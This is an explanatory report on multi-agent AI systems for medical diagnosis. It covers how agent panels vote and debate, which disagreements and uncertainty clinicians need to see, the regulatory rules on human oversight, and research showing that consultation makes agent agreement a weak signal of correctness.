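# Showing clinicians the votes, dissent and uncertainty of multi-agent AI

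## How a panel of AI agents reaches a medical recommendation

A multi-agent medical AI system gives one patient's case to several language-model agents and turns their answers into a single recommendation. A language model is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that produces text in reply to text. An agent is one instance of such a model that answers the case with its own role or instructions, such as "you are a cardiologist". The agents that consider the same case form a panel. They may all run on the same model and differ only in their instructions, or each may run on a different company's model.

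The design copies hospital tumour boards, where cancer specialists from several fields discuss a difficult patient and the doctor in charge leaves with a plan. Developers hope that simulated specialists will likewise catch what a single model misses. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes one such system, MAI-DxO, as a virtual panel of clinicians that can ask questions, order tests and check its own reasoning before it commits to a diagnosis. Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) reports that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The comparison took place in a controlled simulation, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026).

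A doctor using a panel sees the final result on a screen, and what the screen can show depends on what each earlier step produced and saved.

### From the case to a single answer

In an invented case, five AI agents consider a 58-year-old patient with fever, breathlessness and chest pain on breathing in. Pneumonia, an infection of the lung, would explain all three symptoms, but so would a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung. Doctors treat an embolism with blood thinners instead of antibiotics, and it can kill the patient if they miss it.

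The agents receive the case as text covering the patient's history, vital signs and test results. Some systems first convert images or heart tracings into text. In HetMedAgent, which Wang, Hu and colleagues present in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026), separate models turn an electrocardiogram or a heart ultrasound into a written finding with a confidence score, and a language model then reasons from that text. Later steps can't use any detail that the written finding leaves out.

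Next the system assigns roles. Some systems use the same specialists for every patient, while others choose them case by case. *Automated Clinical Problem Detection from SOAP Notes* (2025) describes a manager agent that reads a clinical note and a question, such as whether the patient has sepsis. The manager names the relevant specialties, lists the expertise each one needs, and creates five specialist agents. The choice of specialists can affect the recommendation, since a panel without a lung or clotting specialist may miss the embolism. A doctor who sees only the final recommendation cannot tell which specialties the panel included.

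The agents then answer separately, before reading one another's work. These answers are the first votes, and the system has the most information about disagreement at this point. Each agent has given an answer and a reason, and in some designs also a quotation from the record and a confidence figure. For the invented patient, four agents diagnose pneumonia and one diagnoses pulmonary embolism. This four-to-one split is the vote distribution, and the fifth agent's argument for embolism, with the evidence it cites, is a dissenting rationale.

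In many systems, the agents then consult by reading each other's reasoning, or a summary of it, and may change their answers. Here the fifth agent switches, making the final vote five to nil for pneumonia, although no new test results have come back. A screen with the final votes would read "five of five", while one with the first votes would read "four of five" and include the dissenting agent's argument. Consultation increases agreement but makes it a weaker signal for deciding when to hand a case to a human, according to *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026).

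Finally, the system writes one answer, often as a short, polished summary. The answer usually leaves out the agents' first votes, the reasons for them and which agents changed sides. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) found that this step can lose a correct minority view.

### Three ways of closing the discussion

Every panel needs a rule for turning several answers into one. The simplest is a majority vote, which requires little computation but does not factor in the agents' reasons for their votes.

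Majority voting among AI agents has a mixed record. Lu, Lin and Zhang (2026), in *One Panel Does Not Fit All*, masked the diagnoses in 2,000 discharge summaries from a single US hospital and had several systems pick the correct ones from a list that also contained wrong ones. They scored the picks with F1, a measure out of 100 that falls when a system misses correct diagnoses or accepts wrong ones. With Llama-3.1-70B as the underlying model, a majority vote among agents with identical instructions scored 85.8, against 78.7 for a single agent. The vote did worse than a single agent with Gemma-3-27B (78.2 against 81.1) and slightly worse with GPT-OSS-20B.

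Other systems continue the exchange until the agents agree. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) gives a very simple worked example. Two models each judge whether a diagnosis such as sepsis applies, exchange verdicts and reasons, reconsider, and repeat until they agree or reach a limit on rounds. The user receives the agreed verdict, or "unknown" if they never agreed. The five-specialist system with the manager agent allows up to three rounds. If the specialists still disagree, the manager can replace the team up to twice or make the decision itself.

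"Unknown" is a warning to the doctor, but a manager's decision after three failed rounds looks like any other answer unless the display marks it. The debate stops when the agents agree, so any debate that stops before the limit ends unanimously, even if it began with a serious split. The debate over the invented patient, for example, would end at five to nil.

A lead agent can instead weigh the specialists' arguments. CAMP (Case-Adaptive Multi-agent Panel), which Lu and colleagues built, imitates a senior hospital doctor who calls in consultants. The lead agent reads the case and marks each candidate diagnosis "accept" or "reject". It then picks three specialists to suit the case and tells each one what to look at. In one example, it tells a neurologist to consider an artery that did not show up on a scan and the patient's wide-based gait.

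CAMP's specialists do not consult each other. Each goes through every candidate diagnosis and votes KEEP, REFUSE or NEUTRAL, and adds a quotation from the notes, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a written reason. NEUTRAL lets a specialist abstain outside its field, as when an addiction specialist faces a question about a narrowed neck artery. The system then settles each diagnosis separately:

- If all the specialists who took a side took the same side, and they outnumber the abstainers, their verdict stands.
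- If they took the same side but do not outnumber the abstainers, or if everyone abstained, the lead agent's initial judgment stands.
- If there is at least one KEEP and at least one REFUSE, the lead agent reads all the votes, quotations and reasons and decides on the strength of the arguments.

A panel of three specialists accepts a diagnosis if two vote KEEP and one abstains, but not if one votes KEEP and two abstain. If two vote KEEP and one votes REFUSE, the diagnosis goes to the lead agent.

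Lu and colleagues use a case of mastitis, an inflammation of the breast, to show why weighing the agents' reasoning might work better than counting their votes. Two specialists voted REFUSE because the patient had no signs of inflammation elsewhere in the body and imaging showed no abscess. The infectious-disease specialist voted KEEP because of redness and swelling at the site. The lead agent sided with the minority, reasoning that redness and swelling were positive findings, while an abscess or fever would appear only in more advanced disease. The hospital's diagnosis was mastitis, which a majority vote would have rejected.

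CAMP's handling of the invented patient's clot would depend on how the four pneumonia agents voted on it. If all four voted REFUSE and the fifth agent voted KEEP, the lead agent would have to read the fifth agent's argument. If the four abstained instead, the lead agent would rely on its first impression without reading that argument. CAMP could also accept both diagnoses, since it rules on each one separately and a real patient can have both illnesses.

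On the discharge summaries, CAMP scored 87.5 with Llama, 82.2 with GPT-OSS and 85.1 with Gemma, though on Gemma a method that adds a critic agent did marginally better. CAMP beat a single agent by almost nine points on Llama but by little more than one on GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested (91.3 against 90.0), which suggests that the panel helps weaker models most. In a 200-case check, scores rose as the panel grew from one specialist to three, then levelled off up to seven. All of these figures compare the software's output with hospital records, and no clinician used the output to make a decision.

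Lead agents differ in how much freedom they have. *A Discordance-Aware Multimodal Framework with Multi-Agent Clinical Reasoning* (Ahadian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for knee osteoarthritis in which one agent interprets the condition of the joint and another the patient's pain. When their interpretations conflict, the two agents debate briefly, and a lead consultant agent resolves the conflict by preset rules. The rules use the probability of structural worsening, the pain the patient reports, and the pain expected from the state of the joint.

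The specialists can also supply more than a vote. *Second Opinion Matters* (Kumthekar and Patel, 2025) describes a design from the company Sully.ai in which each specialist model gives a probability for every possible answer. A formula merges these into one set, with an adjustable boost for answers that appear often across the specialists' rankings, even when few rank them first. A final model takes the merged probabilities and the specialists' reasons and returns one result.

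### Why the clinician still decides

A panel works only from the text it receives, and a clinician can find out more. Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues (2025), in *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, print two notes on the same 41-year-old woman with a sore throat. Doctronic, a commercial system with more than 100 agents, listed a viral infection first and strep throat third. The clinician's note adds that the woman's daughter had just had a strep diagnosis, a fact absent from the AI's note, and the clinician treated her for strep. (The reviewing doctor rated neither note superior.)

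Responsibility is another reason. DeepCura's *Best AI for Medical Questions in 2026* (2026), a vendor's account of its own multi-model product, states that the clinician remains the decision-maker and the legally responsible party. Lu and colleagues require physician oversight for any deployment of CAMP and warn that a model's reasons can be fluent but wrong. In Utah, however, Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for about 190 long-term medicines without requiring a physician to approve each renewal, according to Doctronic's *Resource Center*.

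Leaving the decision to a clinician helps only if the clinician actually makes it. Clinicians may instead show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In the Doctronic study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, the system's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent. But the clinicians had received the AI's note before each visit, and Hayat and colleagues, who all own equity in the company, acknowledge that this may have swayed the clinicians towards the AI's answer. The study therefore cannot rule out that automation bias explains some of the agreement.

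Rejecting good advice also harms patients, so appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In the invented case, the doctor should accept the panel's answer if the patient has pneumonia, but must overrule all five agents if the patient has a clot. A screen that shows only the final votes gives the doctor no reason to overrule them.

Some systems try to identify the cases that need a doctor's attention. Deferral is the system's passing of a case to a clinician instead of relying on its own answer. HetMedAgent does this with an uncertainty score, the plain average of three numbers:

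- one minus the highest confidence that any specialist model reports;
- the average disagreement among the specialists' findings;
- a measure of how poorly the steps of the written reasoning fit together.

A clinician reviews the case when the score exceeds a threshold. The first number seems unreliable, because one very confident specialist brings it close to zero no matter how unsure the others are.

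A threshold of this kind, like any confidence percentage shown on a screen, depends on calibration, meaning how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. In a well-calibrated system, about 80 of every 100 answers given with 80 percent confidence should be right. Kumthekar and Patel report that their system's confidence tracked its accuracy closely, while OpenAI's o4-mini was overconfident. They list testing in live clinical scenarios as future work.

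### What current products show

Companies' own documents mostly describe systems that present a conclusion, sometimes with alternatives, but don't show the panel's disagreement. Doctronic advertises an internal debate in which agents challenge each other's conclusions. The patient then receives possible diagnoses with probabilities, and a Doctronic physician who takes the visit automatically gets the summary. The sample notes printed by Hayat and colleagues list four numbered diagnoses, without votes or opposing arguments. OpenEvidence uses a central model to route each question to the most relevant specialist model, so there is no vote to show. It does show doctors a grade for the evidence behind an answer, Fierce Healthcare reported. More than 40 percent of US physicians use OpenEvidence daily, by the company's count in Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26* (2026).

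DeepCura's Clinical Battle Royale feature puts a clinician's question to four models from different companies. AI judges then compare the answers in pairs, with three judges for each pair. The clinician can see all four answers, the ranking, each judge's reasons and the pairs on which the judges disagreed.

Two other systems bring a panel's work to groups of doctors. Oxford University's TrustedMDT agents draft treatment plans for tumour boards to review, with a hospital pilot due to start in early 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agentic AI in action* (2025). In October 2026 Tairex introduced a joint review by AI specialists whose findings physicians can weigh together, but EconoTimes' *Tairex Introduces AI System for Joint Review of Complex Medical Cases* (2026) noted that the company had not announced when or where the system would be used.

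## What clinicians need to know to judge a recommendation quickly

A doctor who reads that all five AI agents diagnosed pneumonia may have only a few minutes to decide whether to believe them. Two research teams interviewed clinicians about what they would need from a multi-agent system before designing a screen for one. Two other teams gave clinicians AI advice on emergency and intensive-care cases and recorded what they did with it. All four studies had few participants. The emergency and intensive-care studies used advice from a single source, so their results apply to multi-agent panels only by analogy.

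### What clinicians asked for

CHORAL is a multi-agent system for psychiatry. It reads data from patients' phones and questionnaires between appointments, and separate agents assess what the data mean for depression, anxiety, stress and sleep. Interviews with 12 psychiatrists shaped its design (Koh, Kang and colleagues, *CHORAL*, 2026).

The psychiatrists wanted the summary first. One said a visit leaves no time for lengthy text, and another would probably not read a screen that gave "everything at once". Koh and colleagues concluded that a display should show the main concerns first, and the evidence and reasoning on request.

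The psychiatrists also described how they reach a judgment. When a patient becomes less active, they check whether the change is unusual for that patient, consider several symptom areas, and then ask how the separate readings fit together and where they conflict, rather than immediately thinking of depression. Koh and colleagues concluded from this that a system should preserve each agent's view and its evidence after combining the views. The psychiatrists did want to inspect the basis of a system's judgments, but the researchers inferred the rule about preserving separate views from how psychiatrists think.

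Their other concern was missing information. Phone data may show that a patient stopped going out but not why, so a psychiatrist would look at earlier records or ask the patient or a relative. CHORAL's designers therefore separated gaps that the system can fill by searching the record from gaps that only a conversation can fill, which the screen should present as questions for the next visit. The daughter's strep infection in the Doctronic sore-throat case was a gap that only a conversation could fill.

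In *Within the MDT Room*, Kuai, Xu and colleagues (2026) had eight clinicians try an existing system in which several agents debate rare-disease cases, then asked them what had gone wrong. They drew on the answers to design their own tool, MDTRoom, named after hospitals' multidisciplinary team meetings.

All eight participants had trouble following which agent had concluded what, and from which evidence. The system printed long passages that mixed citations, inferences and diagnoses, and one participant had to reconstruct the reasoning to see what supported a diagnosis. Seven said that disagreement between agents was useful to know about but hard to find. A cardiologist said that in a real team meeting a dissenting colleague interrupts the conversation, whereas the system had buried conflicting views in neighbouring paragraphs. Three wanted to know which data each agent had used and how it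 had interpreted them, to understand why the agents disagreed.

The clinicians also wanted to see agreement, because it made them more confident in a diagnosis. Showing agreement is riskier, since agents can come to agree merely by reading each other's answers.

Most of the group also wanted to correct a single agent. A laboratory doctor complained that by the time she noticed an agent had misread a test, it had already based several suggestions on the error. A critical-care doctor wanted to give a lab result to just one agent, so that only the relevant reasoning would change. Such a control could save time, but it might also let a clinician steer the agents one by one towards an opinion the clinician already holds.

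The two groups are too small and unusual to represent clinicians in general. The psychiatrists all worked in South Korea and were recruited through a chain of referrals between colleagues, and eight of the 12 had more than ten years' experience. Kuai and colleagues recruited eight participants through social media, each from a different field, including veterinary medicine. All had five to seven years' experience and had used language models for diagnosis before. People who answer an advertisement for such a study may be keener on AI than their colleagues. Clinicians later rated both finished tools, but the interviews recorded only opinions, and a feature that clinicians request may not improve their decisions.

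### What clinicians did when the advice differed from their plan

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) collected both clinicians' requests and their decisions about treating badly injured children, where a team may have minutes to choose between life-saving procedures. In a survey of 19 physicians at one US children's hospital, 17 wanted an AI display to state the recommended treatment. Fifteen wanted the probability that the patient would need it, and as many wanted the patient information behind the recommendation. Only three wanted to know how well the model performed. Some of the nine emergency physicians interviewed separately found a risk level alone hard to use. One would not have known whether "medium risk" meant that the system recommended treatment.

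The team then ran an online experiment with 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers from six hospital systems. Each participant decided whether 12 simulated patients, based on real cases, needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A recorded voice described each patient for about 90 seconds, and participants then had 30 seconds to answer. Three cases came without AI. Three had a display that organized the findings as the voice reported them, and six had the same display plus recommendations that appeared at the end. The researchers wrote the AI's output themselves and made a quarter of the recommendations wrong. Participants knew that the system could make mistakes but not how often.

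The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the recommendations as without AI. Displaying findings alone did not clearly improve decisions compared with no AI, and the difference between the two displays was too small to be sure of. The recommendations may not explain the whole gain. When participants settled on an answer before the voice had finished, and so before any recommendation appeared, they were right 64 percent of the time in cases with recommendations, against 55 or 56 percent in the others.

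In about a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, the participant had moved on to the next patient before it appeared. When participants did see the recommendation, they rarely changed the answer they had already given. If their answer was wrong and the recommendation was correct, they kept their answer 51 times and corrected it 15 times. If their answer was correct and the recommendation was wrong, they kept their answer 29 times and switched twice. Late advice therefore did little harm when it was wrong, but participants also ignored much of the good advice.

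Afterwards, 18 participants said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. Some of those who ignored them thought the advice too crude for decisions with so many factors. Others distrusted a system whose training nobody had explained to them. A surgical resident worried that in a real emergency she might be afraid to go against the AI, despite having "no idea how accurate it is". Few of the physicians in the survey had asked for performance figures, yet without them some participants dismissed the advice and at least one felt pressure to follow it.

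Intensive care allows more time to think. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examines the treatment of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors can give intravenous fluids, vasopressors to raise blood pressure, and later diuretics to remove excess fluid. The right mix is often uncertain. The researchers observed six intensive-care teams at work, then asked 25 fellows (doctors in specialist training) to think aloud while choosing treatment for four difficult patients from real hospital records.

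For three of the four patients, the fellows also saw information from an AI. Depending on the version of the screen, this was unusual features of the case, a risk score, what earlier clinicians had done for similar patients, or a recommended plan. Sivaraman and colleagues call each of these a reasoning cue. They traced how the cues changed the fellows' thinking but did not measure whether the decisions improved.

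Naming an option was often enough to make a fellow consider it. One patient needed more and more oxygen, possibly because he had received too much fluid. Of the 19 fellows whose screens mentioned diuretics, 12 considered giving them and nine did. Only one of the six fellows without AI considered diuretics. It is unknown whether the mention improved their decisions, since the hospital's own doctors had continued the vasopressors and given no fluids.

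When the advice contradicted their plan, the fellows reacted in several ways:

- Some second-guessed themselves, particularly when the screen showed that hardly any earlier clinician had done what they intended.
- Some rejected the advice and found a better reason for their own plan. One fellow, who disagreed with a suggestion to withhold vasopressors, looked for an explanation and arrived at kidney failure caused by liver disease.
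- Some adapted the advice, for example by holding back a second vasopressor until they had seen how the patient responded to fluids.

The clinicians seldom adopted a plan that went against their own assessment. When they did, the surprising advice had first led them to a new explanation of the patient's condition.

The fellows ignored information that was irrelevant to the decision they were making. They saw little use for AI where guidelines already settled the matter, except as confirmation. They disliked options that no reasonable doctor would choose, and a risk of death did not help a fellow who was trying to work out how to get the patient off vasopressors. Unusual features of a patient had a visible effect, but features shared with similar patients did not. For one patient, the screen showed a flag for a history of heart-valve disease, a reason to limit fluids, although a recent heart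 scan had found none. The flag led four of the five fellows who saw it to look for further signs to resolve this conflict, and they decided that she could tolerate more fluid.

### Five questions for the screen

These studies suggest five questions that a screen should answer, listed in the order a hurried doctor is likely to need them. The sample answers are for the same invented patient with fever, breathlessness and chest pain. In them, the agent that diagnosed an embolism had found a swollen calf recorded in the notes, a possible sign of a leg clot that could travel to the lung.

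1. What does the panel recommend? Treatment for pneumonia. This item has the best evidence: most of the surveyed trauma physicians wanted a recommendation, and participants in the experiment made better decisions with one than without AI.
2. What else could it be? A pulmonary embolism. The evidence comes from the sepsis study, where naming an option led more fellows to consider it. That better decisions would follow is an inference.
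3. Which finding divides the agents? The swollen calf, which one agent treated as important and four did not mention. Clinicians asked for this in the MDTRoom interviews, and the heart-valve case shows how a conflicting finding can direct attention. Its benefit for decisions about a panel's advice is an inference.
4. What would settle it? A CT scan of the lung arteries. This item is mostly inference. The psychiatrists looked for missing information when a case was unclear, and the intensive-care doctors often gave a small amount of treatment to see how the patient responded. None of the four studies tested a screen that names the deciding test.
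5. How often is such advice wrong? The system's error rate in similar past cases. This is also an inference, and the survey counts against it, since only three of 19 physicians asked for performance figures. The case for including it is that participants in the experiment named the lack of such information as a problem.

The order of the list is also an inference. The psychiatrists wanted a summary, which supports putting the main conclusion first, but no team compared different orders of the other items. The list also leaves out the wish to correct a single agent, because that requires a control rather than an answer.

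### Whether disagreement is worth the clinician's time

The third question assumes that a busy doctor gains something from knowing about a disagreement. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) makes the philosophical case for this, though it discusses a clinician and a single AI system. Its example is a 75-year-old with a small clot in a lung artery and a history of gut bleeding. An imaginary AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor can see that the patient is stable, knows the patient fears another bleed, and prefers to monitor without treatment.

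Earlier proposals would have the doctor defer to the AI, let the doctor overrule it, or bring in a second doctor to decide. Pozzi and colleagues object that all three focus on who prevails, when the cause of the disagreement may be more informative. The AI may have worked mainly from the scan, while the doctor has also met the patient. They may weigh the same evidence differently, or disagree about whether a new clot or a new bleed is the worse risk. Once the doctor knows the cause, she can look for more evidence, repeat a test or change the dose. In the example, she might choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the AI had proposed.

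On this view, agreement deserves scrutiny too, because the clinician and the AI can both be wrong. Pozzi and colleagues adopt the term "false confirmation" for such cases. In the trauma experiment, when a recommendation contradicted a participant's wrong answer, the participant corrected it in 15 of 66 decisions. When a wrong recommendation agreed with a wrong answer, the participant corrected it in only one of 27. The numbers are small, but they support the concern and suggest that participants were more likely to correct their mistakes when the recommendation disagreed with them.

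The main objection is that disagreement takes time and reduces confidence. A clot in the lung needs prompt treatment, and Pozzi and colleagues themselves reject an automatic second opinion partly because the delay could harm the patient. Finding the cause of a disagreement also takes time. In the trauma experiment, recommendations did not make participants slower, but they had limited time to deliberate. One surgeon found it "discomfiting" when the AI disagreed and began to second-guess their own judgment. An emergency doctor changed some answers without always being sure the changes were right.

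The example also makes compromise look easier than it often is. A doctor can compromise on treatment by shortening a course of blood thinners, but a diagnosis of pneumonia and a diagnosis of a clot have no sensible midpoint. Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard procedure for handling disagreements because the causes vary so much, which leaves a doctor in a hurry with little guidance.

This argument applies only partly to panels. It depends on the doctor and the AI having different evidence, but the agents on a panel often read the same text, and they may disagree only because of their instructions or chance. A split therefore seems most worth the doctor's time when the screen links it to a finding the doctor can check, such as the swollen calf.

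### What the law requires

US law gives developers a reason to show the basis of a recommendation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software for health professionals does not count as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth requires that professionals be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

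The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the criteria in a non-binding guidance document, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version dates from 29 January 2026. It replaced one from 6 January, which had replaced the 2022 guidance, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

The FDA (2026) recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how it performed in validation studies. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and point out unknowns, such as missing or corrupted data. The FDA also advises developers to avoid information overload by prioritizing the information that matters most for the decision and making further detail available. This is close to what the psychiatrists asked for. The recommendations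 for this criterion do not mention votes or dissent within a system.

Software normally fails the third criterion if it gives a specific diagnosis or directive instead of options. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate. One of the FDA's examples allows a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. A screen that showed only "pneumonia" while a clot remained plausible would not fit that example.

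Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion no matter how much information it shows, because the FDA considers that the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. The trauma display would therefore count as a device, and a panel that advises on a possible lung clot in an emergency department probably would too. Software that analyses medical images or heart tracings is a device even when the decision isn't urgent.

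Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Pozzi and colleagues quote its provision that the people overseeing a system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. As adopted in 2024, the article also requires them to be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. It does not specify what a screen must contain.

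These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*.

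## What a vote count says about the chance of error

The invented panel first voted four to one for pneumonia and finally five to zero, but neither count gives the probability that the patient has pneumonia. A vote count is good evidence only if the agents reached their answers separately and tend to make different mistakes, and recent experiments give reason to doubt that either condition holds.

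### Why separate answers can be evidence

Suppose three agents each get 70 percent of yes-or-no questions right and make their mistakes independently. All three are right on 34.3 percent of questions (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and all three are wrong on 2.7 percent, so when they agree, they are right about 93 percent of the time. When they split two to one, the majority is right only 70 percent of the time, the same as a single agent, because the dissenting vote cancels out one of the majority's votes.

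The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If voters are independent and better than chance, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches 100 percent as the group grows. Without independence, adding voters may not improve accuracy at all. Three copies of one agent that always gave the same answer would still be right only 70 percent of the time.

### How consultation weakens the signal

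Nguyen Van and colleagues, in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, measured what happens to agreement when agents read about each other's reasoning. Their November 2026 study used three agents and nine calls to a language model per question:

1. One call names three specialist roles that suit the question.
2. Three calls produce separate analyses, each with a first vote.
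3. One call condenses the analyses into a report of three to five sentences.
4. In three more calls, each agent reads the report and the opening of its own analysis, then keeps or changes its vote.
5. One call reads the three final positions and gives the system's answer.

The team ran this with three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B) on 1,272 four-option exam questions from MedQA, which draws on the US medical licensing exam, and 2,000 from VM14K, a Vietnamese benchmark. The ranges below cover the three models.

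| | MedQA, first votes | MedQA, final votes | VM14K, first votes | VM14K, final votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a unanimous vote | 56–90% | 84–97% | 41–79% | 65–95% |
| Unanimous answers that were right | 80–94% | 71–92% | 64–80% | 54–73% |
| Questions with a unanimous wrong vote | 5–11% | 8–24% | 15–19% | 26–30% |
| AUROC of agreement for detecting errors | 67–69 | 54–57 | 62–65 | 54–56 |

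Here, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the agents agreed more on a randomly chosen question the system got right than on a randomly chosen question it got wrong, with a tie counting as half. A score of 100 would mean that agreement always tells the two apart, and 50 is no better than a coin toss. Consultation reduced agreement from a modestly useful sign of a correct answer to a nearly useless one.

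Using final votes instead of first votes to decide which questions to defer to a clinician can leave more errors in the system's answers. Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers itself. At 80 percent coverage, it defers the 20 percent of questions with the weakest agreement. For every 1,000 MedQA questions, Qwen3-32B would answer 800. About 82 of those answers would be wrong if the questions were selected by first votes, about 124 if by final votes, and about 134 if at random.

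A final vote of three of three does not show the chance of error, because it can follow either a unanimous first vote or a two-to-one split. On MedQA, unanimous final answers were right 81 to 94 percent of the time when the first vote was also unanimous, but 58 to 63 percent of the time when it was split.

Growing agreement was a problem because dissenters switched to the majority almost regardless of who was right. A lone dissenter with the correct answer switched to the wrong majority in 59 to 72 percent of cases, and one with a wrong answer switched in 63 to 78 percent. Nguyen Van and colleagues replayed the recorded votes under different rules. When every dissenter switched at the same rate, right or wrong, the AUROC was 54 to 57, as in the real runs. When only mistaken dissenters switched, the panels were about as unanimous as before, but the AUROC stayed between 61 and 68.

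Consultation did not improve accuracy either. The final answers' accuracy was within 1.2 percentage points of that of a majority vote on the first answers. On MedQA, the final answers were 0.9 to 4.4 points less accurate than the most common of five separate answers from the same model.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers an explanation for such results. It models an agent's belief as something like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour per answer. Each time the agent reads another agent's answer, a ball of that colour goes in. Over several rounds the urn can shift a long way towards one colour, and the agent becomes surer of its answer. But the direction of the shift depends on which balls happened to go in, so the expected share of the correct colour stays the same. Such a process is called a martingale. The proof holds only if agents weigh each other's answers by number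 and not by quality, which a good debate is supposed to prevent.

In one set of tests, five agents running on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9 percent across seven benchmarks with a simple majority vote. The best of nine debate formats averaged 73.8 percent, and a single agent averaged 72.1 percent. On professional-medicine questions, however, debate scored about two points higher than voting with Qwen and about two points lower with Llama-3.1-8B. Debate also scored up to two points higher when the Qwen agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. Discussion among agents with specialist roles may therefore improve the answer, even if it makes the vote count a less reliable guide to the chance of error.

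The loss also appears in a quite different system. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) studied a system that draws eight answers from a single model, looks up medical texts when they differ, and repeats until all eight agree or eight rounds have passed. On MedQA, first-round agreement had an AUROC of 68 and final agreement had an AUROC of 51. Part of that drop is inevitable, since a system that stops at unanimity gives nearly every question the same final score. The prompt for later rounds also includes an instruction to answer "towards lower entropy", which in effect tells the model to converge. The number of rounds was more informative, as 13 percent of answers were wrong when all eight matched in the first round and 58 percent were wrong when agreement took four rounds.

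All of this evidence comes from multiple-choice exams and models of modest size, and the Nguyen Van study allowed only one round of consultation. Real clinical notes often lack the facts needed to reach an answer, which exam questions provide. Agents that defer to a majority on exams would probably also defer on messier cases, but nobody has shown whether this is true of the models now in commercial products.

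### When agents make the same mistakes

Showing the first votes solves only half the problem. Agents can answer separately and still go wrong together, because they learned from similar text or run on the same model. A formula from survey statistics estimates how much this costs:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of agents and r is the correlation between their errors, measured over many cases with known answers. r is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the agents always fail on the same cases.

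The formula is based on how much an average of votes varies by chance. With n unrelated votes, the variance of the average is that of one vote divided by n. If every pair has correlation r, this variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number of votes is the number of unrelated votes whose average would vary just as much. Five agents with r = 0.6 count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, unrelated votes. Adding more agents barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here.

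This calculation treats all pairs of agents as equally correlated and all agents as about equally reliable. It also describes how much an average varies, which is not the same as how often a majority is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs cannot show how often all the models fail at once. An invented example with two panels of three agents, each facing four yes-or-no cases, shows why:

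| Case | Agents wrong in panel A | Agents wrong in panel B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 1 |

In both panels, every agent is wrong on two cases and every pair is wrong together on one. The correlation is zero, so the formula credits both panels with three full votes. Yet a unanimous vote is always right in panel A and always wrong in panel B. Real panels are not this extreme, but the gap exists in practice. When Chen gave 67 models a set of maths problems, all of them failed on 5.2 percent, more than twice the share that the pairwise correlations predicted. (This rests on only 17 problems.)

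Measured correlations vary widely with the task. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. Chen's averages were similar, at 0.38 and 0.46 on two sets of questions. The highest correlations come from forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. By the formula, those three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The value of 0.6 used above is therefore plausible, but it was not measured on a medical panel.

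Stronger agents should make fewer mistakes, but disagreement between them may expose a smaller share of the mistakes that remain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against the one-third expected from random guessing. The rate was higher among more accurate models.

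Models that share an error can also outvote those that are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, which is a reason to show dissent, but someone must still work out which dissenter to believe.

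The nearest evidence for medicine is how often unanimous first votes are wrong. Besides MedQA, where the figure was 13 percent, Wang and colleagues tested MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions. All eight answers agreed on the first vote for 29 percent of these questions, and 79 percent of those unanimous answers were wrong. Drawing eight answers from one small model is close to a worst case for shared errors, but many medical panels also run all their agents on a single model.

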